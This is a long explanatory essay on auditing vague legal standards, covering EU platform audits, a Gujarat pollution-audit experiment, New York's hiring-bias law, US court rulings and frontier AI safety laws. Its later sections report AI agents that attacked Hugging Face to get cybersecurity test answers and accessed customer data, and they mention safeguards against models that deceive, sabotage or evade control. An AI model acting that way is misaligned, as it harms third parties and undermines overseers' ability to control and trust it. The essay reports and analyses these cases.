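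Auditors have not agreed on how an investigation should affect the overall opinion. According to KPMG, X received a negative overall opinion in the second round because of the number of investigations, although it received no negative conclusion on any individual duty. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

The evidence does not prove that X replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one. The second report, published by X (2025), covers a later period, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and X may have had other reasons for changing auditors. BDO's caution could also come from real doubt about what the Act requires. When the law is this vague, an outsider can't easily tell an auditor who is unsure from one who is protecting a client.

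### Clear limits and false reports in Gujarat

A field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat helps separate the two explanations, because the law there was precise. It sets numerical limits on specific pollutants, such as 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic meter of boiler exhaust. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, take measurements and report them to the state regulator.

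The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator had to certify auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. Nobody could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements they reported.

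Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose their own.
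- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

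Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, as the next table shows.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
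|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system had also cut their pollution, to an average 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

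Auditing firms reported more honestly when the plant no longer hired and paid them, even though they measured the same pollutants against the same limits. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems, and the difference in reporting remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so better auditors do not explain the result.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, for example, and repeat measurements would help less if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that plants had reason to fear. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to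 about 10% of them. More honest audits might change much less in New York, where a bad result carries no penalty under the law.

The Gujarat case shows that a precise measure does not protect an audit if the auditor depends on the client, but the reform there still needed a precise measure to work. The researchers could pay auditors for accuracy only because a second team could measure the same chimney and expect a similar number. If two auditors disagreed about whether X had assessed its risks "diligently," that would not show that either was dishonest. New York's impact ratio is closer to the Gujarat case because a second auditor could recompute it. For a similar reform to work in Europe, auditors of systemic risk would first need criteria that two of them could apply in the same way.

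### The case for letting auditors decide

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to leave auditors some choice. One is that they can adapt much faster than legislators and regulators. TikTok used to show people explanations of why it had recommended a video, and researchers found some of them to be false. By the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, the feature had disappeared. A legal test written for it would have become useless, but an auditor could have moved on to whatever replaced it. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but the Commission did not publish its guidelines on protecting minors until July 2025.

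Services also differ too much for one test to suit them all. A marketplace and a video site pose different risks, so the Commission's rules instruct auditors to use professional judgment and adapt their methods to the service. New York's use of the median, even when an employer's real cut-off is different, shows the problem with leaving out judgment. Solarova and colleagues criticize the inconsistency of the audits they found, but warn that too much standardization could produce rigid tests that fit neither the platform nor the way its algorithms change.

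Holznagel treats disagreement between auditors as an advantage. Courts of first instance often disagree about how to read a new law, and their arguments help settle what it means. Auditors could do the same if they published their interpretations. FTI came close to this when it judged whether X's terms of service were written in clear language. It applied specific readability tests and stated the benchmark, so readers could challenge it.

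Most auditors in Europe were free to interpret the law but chose not to, and EY gave up that freedom by contract. The likely reasons are fear of liability and reluctance to contradict a client. Giving auditors more legal discretion is an attractive idea, but it would not remove either reason. Disagreement between auditors also differs from disagreement between courts in an important way, because a company can choose its auditor.

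Discretion also makes audits harder to compare. In *Code & conduct*, a policy report based on the New York interviews, Groves (2024) describes creating a standard test as one of the law's few successes. Groves also recommends that lawmakers set measures suited to each risk and region, while accepting that some risks cannot be reduced to a number.

The case for auditor discretion is stronger for choosing how to test than for deciding what counts as a failure. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated accounts, some posing as children and some as adults, and compare what the platform shows them. An auditor is well placed to choose how many accounts to create and how they should behave, and to change both when the platform changes. But researchers have no agreed threshold for when a difference in advertising amounts to profiling. If the auditor or the platform sets that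 threshold, the platform can influence what counts as a failure, even though it has the most to lose from failing.

Official guidance can supply some of these thresholds without a new law. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies in the third round compared their practices with the Commission's guidelines on minors, which they had not done a year earlier. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had apparently kept FTI after the first negative rating, so an auditor does not always lose a client by reaching a negative conclusion.

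## What regulators and courts can do with an undefined term

Only a regulator or court can fine a company that fails an audit, and it must identify which duty the company broke. Under Local Law 144, New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can charge an employer with failing to provide a required audit, posting or notice, but not with bias, because the law sets no threshold for bias.

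### Enforcement in New York

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but, as *Null Compliance* notes, the law does not specify what counts as one violation. At the lowest rate, an employer that screens 1,000 applicants in a day with an unaudited tool would owe $500 if the tool counts as one violation and $500,000 if each applicant does.

The department relies on complaints. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no power to investigate proactively and gives job-seekers no right to sue. The paper, published in 2024, reported no known complaints. The EEOC handles the disparities themselves, but it would usually learn of them only through a discrimination claim.

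The State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the law's first two years called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary of the main findings, operators at 311, the city's public information line, misrouted 75% of the reviewers' test calls about hiring tools, so those calls never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

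These were potential breaches, and one company may account for several, so the figures do not give a rate of lawbreaking. But vague wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference between one and 17, because the city's rule lists what an audit summary must contain. According to DLA Piper, one cause was that the department's staff did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

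The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because the law's coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, and a posted audit doesn't show that. There is little evidence yet of what has changed. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, were still citing the Comptroller's review in August for the gaps in the city's enforcement.

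### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

New York could try to go further and punish bias itself, but the US Constitution limits how vague such a law can be. The law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it forbids, and its standards must be clear enough to guard against arbitrary enforcement. Courts can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it fails either test, and they apply the tests more strictly when the law affects speech.

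In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied these tests to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on children's privacy online. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Act banned companies from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. It allowed some other uses only for a compelling reason "in the best interests of children". Fines could reach $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

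California gave the court some clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges were more concerned about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and the Act gave no guidance on whether these counted as harm. Because the Act referred to harm to "a child", a company with millions of young users could be liable if even one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material.

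California also argued that companies were safe if they did not know of any harm. The court disagreed, because a company cannot judge whether it has reason to know of a "material detriment" without knowing what counts as one. A related ban on "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine a user's choices, had the same fault because the Act defined the designs but not the harm.

A ban on "biased" hiring software would be open to a similar challenge, because an employer could not tell from the word whether to equalize selection rates or error rates. When base rates differ, no useful tool can do both. Local Law 144 largely avoids the problem because it specifies which ratio to calculate and does not penalize a low one. This narrowness makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also leaves the audits with little substance.

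Some fairly loose wording has survived so far. The Act requires companies to estimate users' ages with a "reasonable level of certainty" appropriate to the risks. The trial court rejected the vagueness challenge to this provision but blocked it on free speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit then lifted the block and sent the issue back for more evidence. Unlike the "materially detrimental" wording, this provision offers a safe alternative to a company that is unsure of its estimates, which is to give every user the protections meant for children.

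The court was deciding only whether NetChoice was likely to win, so its conclusions are not final. The privacy group EPIC, which supported California in the case, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that the state could remove the vague terms and keep the substance of the provisions. EPIC says newer versions of the code in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit those terms.

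### When a report becomes an opinion

A court can also strike down a requirement because of what it makes a company say. The First Amendment's protection of speech includes a right not to speak, and any duty to publish a report affects that right. US courts are lenient when a government makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. If the government compels an opinion on a contested subject, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so.

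In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered AB 587, a California law on large social media companies. Twice a year, each company had to report whether its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and, if so, how. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged in each category. Omissions and misstatements could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

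California called the requirement a transparency measure and noted that a company without a definition did not have to invent one. The court asked, "transparency into what?" A report on whether a company treats posts about election fraud as misinformation would reveal its view on a heated political subject. The judges suggested less intrusive options, such as having a company disclose whether it moderates a category, without having to define that category, or publish a sample of removed posts, but did not promise that either would be lawful.

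The state settled, and a final judgment in March 2025 permanently barred it from enforcing the requirement to report on those categories, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The duty to post terms of service, which X had not challenged on appeal, still stands. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman doubts the value of what is left because he expects companies' compliance teams to water down their disclosures.

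In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), decided three weeks before the X ruling, the same three Ninth Circuit judges blocked another part of the children's privacy law. The provision required companies to assess whether each new service posed a risk of "material detriment to children", and to plan how to reduce that risk before launch. One factor was whether children might see harmful content. California argued that a company could estimate this risk without giving an opinion on what was harmful. The court used one of the state's own examples to show that this was impossible. If a service shows more material on eating disorders to a student who is researching them for school, the company has to decide whether that material is harmful before it can report a risk.

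The court held that the First Amendment applied to the confidential reports even though only the government would read them. It also criticized the state for delegating to companies the "controversial question" of what harms children. The lack of a definition helped make this law vulnerable, although a legislature might leave a term undefined for flexibility.

| Duty in California law | Outcome | Reason |
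|---|---|---|
| Post terms of service | In force | X did not appeal |
| Report definitions of hate speech and similar categories | Permanently barred | Compelled opinion |
| Assess and reduce the risk of harm to children | Blocked in 2024 | Compelled opinion |
| Avoid data uses "materially detrimental" to a child | Blocked in 2026 | Vagueness |
| Avoid "dark patterns" that harm a child | Blocked in 2026 | Vagueness |
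| Estimate users' ages with reasonable certainty | Block lifted in 2026 | The trial court must reconsider |

The 2024 ruling contrasted these reports with another California rule, which requires businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers to disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct that data. The court regarded those counts as purely factual. It added that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem".

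An impact ratio resembles those counts because an auditor calculates it from records using a published formula. A statement on whether a model is "fair" or "politically neutral" looks much more like the reports the court blocked. This is only an inference, because none of the three cases involved hiring software or an outside auditor, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Colorado. An employer could also object that it is being forced to accuse itself of bias when it must publish a low ratio under the title "bias audit", since a low ratio does not prove bias.

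Courts may also change where they draw the line between facts and opinions. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) criticizes the court's reasoning that social media companies had no economic motive for what they put in the reports. Any corporate disclosure can affect a company's income if customers use it to decide whether to buy. On that view, far more reports might count as commercial speech, which courts protect less. Goldman still thinks AB 587 was unconstitutional, but for other reasons.

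### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposed a broad duty of care on developers and users of "high-risk" systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech. The state repealed and replaced the act the following month, before it had taken effect.

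According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law, SB 26-189, drops the Colorado AI Act's risk management programs and impact assessments. Instead, a company that uses automated technology to "materially influence" an important decision, such as whether to hire someone or grant a loan, must tell people in advance. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. They can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have someone with the power to overrule the decision review it.

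Under the new law, regulators don't have to prove that a system discriminates, but they still have to prove that the law covers it. An output "materially influences" a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor. This test appears broader than New York's. An employer that gives a video-interview score a third of the weight could escape Local Law 144 but would struggle to call that weight trivial. The attorney general has asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for "de minimis", according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report. As in New York, an official will decide much of the law's scope after it has passed.

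The attorney general's office told businesses it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted to the law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this phrase is undefined and does not bind the office. The Chamber wants at least a year to comply, or a written enforcement policy with a chance to correct mistakes. The law already gives companies 60 days to fix a violation the attorney general considers fixable, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right expires in 2030.

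On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is less clear whether the state will be able to enforce it then. In April, at the request of xAI and the attorney general, a federal court barred the state from starting investigations or other enforcement under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. If that remains true in January, companies will have new duties, but no regulator will be able to punish them for a breach.

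An opinion piece in the Colorado magazine Yellow Scene argues that the rewrite strengthened xAI's free speech claim because little remains in the law except disclosure duties. The rewrite does make the claim easier to isolate. But a notice that a company used software in a decision states a fact about the company's own business, and courts usually treat requirements to disclose such facts leniently. The 2024 act's duty to guard against discrimination required judgments that were much more contested.

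### What happens when nobody settles the meaning

*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how companies helped decide what a vague law required of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination without explaining what an employer had to do to comply. Employers created written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, and personnel managers and lawyers spread these from company to company until they seemed normal. Judges then began to treat the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked.

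Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors need something they can check, so organizations produce records and control systems for them to examine. In his view, audits over time focus more on those systems than on the work the systems are supposed to control.

Power's account fits New York fairly well. The city turned "bias" into a ratio that an auditor can calculate from a spreadsheet, and left out age and disability. Auditors who gave random scores to imaginary applicants could still carry out an audit, but it revealed nothing about the tool. A ratio based on real applicants does measure what happened to people, which many European auditors did not do when they checked whether a platform had documented its risks.

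Edelman's account fits less well. It suggests that employers would display their audits as proof of good conduct, but the student investigators found reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Many of the others may not have been required to post one, but an audit also carries a legal risk that an equal opportunity policy does not. According to *Null Compliance*, no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published an audit, so some had good reason not to find out how their tools performed.

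Official acceptance, the last stage of Edelman's process, has barely begun, and employers that have had an audit are still subject to other discrimination laws. The closest parallel is the department's review of 32 companies, in which officials seem to have accepted documents with visible faults. That could be the deference Edelman described, but it could also be that staff ignored their own workbook. The process took decades under the Civil Rights Act, and the city began enforcing its law only in 2023, so it is too early to rule out the same process here.

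### Broad terms that courts do enforce

Undefined terms can work well in other areas of law. Courts routinely decide whether a driver or a surgeon took "reasonable care", and financial auditors give opinions on whether a company's accounts are "fairly presented", though neither phrase has a formula. Judges and juries have applied "reasonable care" to so many accidents that lawyers can often predict the outcome of a new case, and expert witnesses can explain what a competent surgeon would have done. Auditors have detailed accounting standards to help them judge whether accounts are fairly presented.

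Courts do not always defer to industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their boats with working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although radios were not yet standard in the industry. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), the same court upheld the convictions of three accountants over misleading accounts, even though expert witnesses had testified that the accounts were consistent with accepted principles. Professional standards largely determined what "misleading" meant, but the court did not treat compliance with them as conclusive.

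These examples are good evidence that a law need not reduce every property to a number. They are less helpful to a legislature that writes "safe" or "unbiased" into a new law and expects auditors to begin at once, because there is not yet a similar body of cases or standards for interpreting those words.

A phrase borrowed from another area of law may still be unclear in its new setting. California argued that "best interests of children" in its privacy law was clear because family courts had long used a similar phrase in custody cases. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the phrase was clear in custody cases, where a judge hears evidence about one child and decides what should happen to that child. But the privacy law asked companies to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use a service. An audit of a widely used AI model involves the same kind of general prediction, while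 a lawsuit by one rejected applicant is closer to a custody case.

Courts can define a term only if cases reach them. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, Colorado's new law expressly rules out private lawsuits, and a violation that a company corrects within the 60 days Colorado allows may never lead to a court decision. These limits protect companies from opportunistic claims and from penalties for honest mistakes. They also prevent most of the kinds of disputes that gave "reasonable care" its meaning, which leaves the regulator to define the term through rules, as New York's department did with the impact ratio.

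Discrimination suits are still possible, and Colorado's law directs courts to divide liability between a tool's developer and the company that used it according to their share of the fault. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer will generally not be liable if the company used the tool in a way the developer never intended. Judges will have to decide what makes a tool discriminatory, using evidence about a particular employer and job, and their decisions could eventually give auditors criteria that the legislature did not provide.

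## What current rules ask of frontier AI developers, and who sets the test

Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly avoided defining "safe". They require each developer to write down how it will manage the most serious risks and then to do what it wrote, so the developer sets much of the test it has to pass. Among US states, only Illinois has passed a law that makes an outside auditor check the result, and those audits do not start until 2028. The main rules stood as follows in December 2026:

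| Rule | Who is covered | Property | Who sets the test | Outside audit | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforcement since August 2026) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risk | The developer, but the European Commission can disagree | No, though a voluntary code calls for outside evaluations | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
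| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers with a model over 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Catastrophic risk | The developer | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | Catastrophic risk | The developer | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Catastrophic risk | The developer | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
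| White House accord (voluntary, September 2026) | The six companies that signed | Models working as intended | The companies | Promised, with no completion date | No legal penalty |

### Which companies and which risks

Most of these rules use numerical thresholds to decide who is covered, which leaves less room for dispute than a test based on how much weight an employer gives a hiring score. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share two thresholds: a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU AI Act has no revenue test and presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure. A developer can try to rebut that presumption.

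Outsiders rarely know how much computing power went into a model, so they could still struggle to tell whether a company without an audit report needs one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement from January 2027 and the state to publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone could then compare the list with the audit reports on companies' websites. A company that wrongly failed to file would still escape notice, but New York City has no such list for its hiring law. The amendment replaced the bill's whole text eight days before the bill passed both houses, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate adopted two more amendments the same day as this one, so the final wording may differ in places.

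California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in some detail. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it comes from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

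These figures specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose one developer disregards any catastrophe it considers less likely than 1 in 100 a year, and another disregards only those below 1 in 10,000. Both could say they manage every "material" risk, and the law sets no probability threshold that would prove either wrong. NetChoice (2026), the trade association that challenged California's child privacy law, also objects that neither companies nor auditors can measure "meaningful human oversight".

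The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "systemic risk", for a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Digital Services Act uses the same phrase for the risks of large platforms, but the two laws define it separately.

### Turning a company's promise into a duty

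The three state laws work in much the same way. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. It must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. If the developer departs from its framework or makes a false statement about following it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

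This method lets a regulator enforce a safety rule without first defining what makes a model safe. If a framework promises that the developer will test whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, an investigator can compare the date of the test with the date of the release. The method also weakens the vagueness objection that defeated parts of California's child privacy law, because a company would struggle to argue that it had no notice of a rule it wrote. It also addresses a weakness of voluntary promises, which companies could previously break at little legal risk.

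A developer can't violate a statement in its framework that commits it to nothing. *Show Your Work*, published in 2026 by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that several developers' frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor can't meaningfully check. The Illinois amendment lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and how the developer secures its unreleased models. A developer breaks the law if its framework omits any of these subjects, but not if it covers all ten with very lenient thresholds.

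A developer can also revise its framework. The Illinois text requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a new model crossed a threshold that would require expensive safeguards, the law would not stop the developer from raising the threshold, releasing the model and publishing its reasons up to a month later. Doing so might bring bad publicity, though there are also honest reasons to revise a framework as the technology changes.

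Legal force may make companies' commitments vaguer. When a framework was voluntary, a specific commitment carried little risk for a company. Now an attorney general can sue over each one, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". A company that wants to reassure customers still has a reason to be specific, and it is too early to know which pressure will be stronger.

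### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company for the first time treated one of its models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

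OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed them only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

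The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework to mean that the model's cybersecurity rating was enough to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI said the answer depended on how autonomous the model was. The company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, the company had written the condition, chosen how to measure it and judged the result.

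OpenAI disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, and a company has some claim to know what its own document was supposed to mean. But a framework does little to restrain a release if the company can decide what the framework means on release day. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Existing law doesn't clearly determine which reading should prevail. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they also tend to interpret an unclear rule in the defendant's favor when breaking it carries a penalty.

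California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public ruling since on what the framework means. According to Nolan, the fines could have run into millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company adopt any safety plan it likes, and change it, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

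### Why California sued under older laws

The state did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different event. In July 2026 about 700 of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about its safety practices. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares.

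Xinhua's account mentions no claim under SB 53, and the law's definitions may help explain why. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only when this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face found that the attackers had been trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. That is a serious intrusion, but well below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the older laws, the state has to show that OpenAI misled people or interfered with public rights, but it doesn't have to prove a catastrophic risk.

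California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If the allegation is right, an auditor with access to the company's records could have found the discrepancy without measuring how safe any model was. But the auditor would have needed a definition of losing control, because the discrepancy might reflect different ideas of what counts as an incident as well as a failure to disclose. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. None of these allegations has been proved in court.

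### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU also starts from a framework that the developer writes, but its regulator does not have to accept the developer's test. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It gives few details, so most large developers rely on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. Signing it gives a company a recognized way to show compliance with the act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here.

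The code narrows systemic risk to four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must justify those choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This gives public officials a chance to object to a weak threshold, which the state laws do not clearly do.

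The code also calls for outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer may skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. These evaluations are not audits, because nobody outside the company has to report on whether it followed its framework as a whole. An evaluator might find that a model can help a novice with certain steps in making a weapon, but the developer then decides whether that result is acceptable under the framework.

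Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a developer that earns $20 billion, while the most Illinois could collect for a first violation is $1 million. Like courts and auditors elsewhere, the Commission will have difficulty rejecting a developer's threshold as too lenient, because it will have to explain what the right threshold was, and the act does not contain one.

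### The first audit mandate, in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act once had an audit requirement too, but according to the NYU center, the state removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its own audit requirement. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

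From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. The audit will not determine whether the framework itself is good, so a company that promises to run three easy tests and runs them should pass.

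This resembles the first audits under the Digital Services Act, in which EY measured Facebook against definitions that Facebook had supplied. Holznagel argued that the Act did not permit this. The Illinois legislature intended it, and there is a sensible argument for it. The NYU center notes that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, so an auditor would have little basis for deciding whether a model is safe, but could more easily establish whether a company did what it said it would.

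Under Illinois SB 315, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US finance, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a detailed body of rules for examining company accounts. Frontier models have no equivalent, and NetChoice's *Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that the state has therefore imposed a duty with no defined methodology, no standards for what audits should assess and no system for certifying auditors. The NYU center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to develop these, and that the law will encourage them to. It suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

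NetChoice's objection is stronger against an audit of safety than against the audit Illinois requires. General standards such as ISAE 3000 already cover how to gather evidence and report on many kinds of subject, but they can't supply a clear framework. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of the framework and the Midas Project's, or ask the client which it meant.

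The other phrase is "substantially complied", which the auditor must say the developer has or has not done. Suppose a framework promises 20 tests before each release and the developer runs 19. Most people would probably call that substantial compliance. They might disagree if it ran only 15, or if the one test it skipped was for biological weapons. The auditor has to describe any material deviations, so readers may learn what the developer left out.

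To protect the auditor's independence, the amendment bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. The amendment doesn't prevent a developer from replacing an auditor it found too strict. It also leaves unclear whether consulting income counts as a financial interest.

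The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information removed and why.

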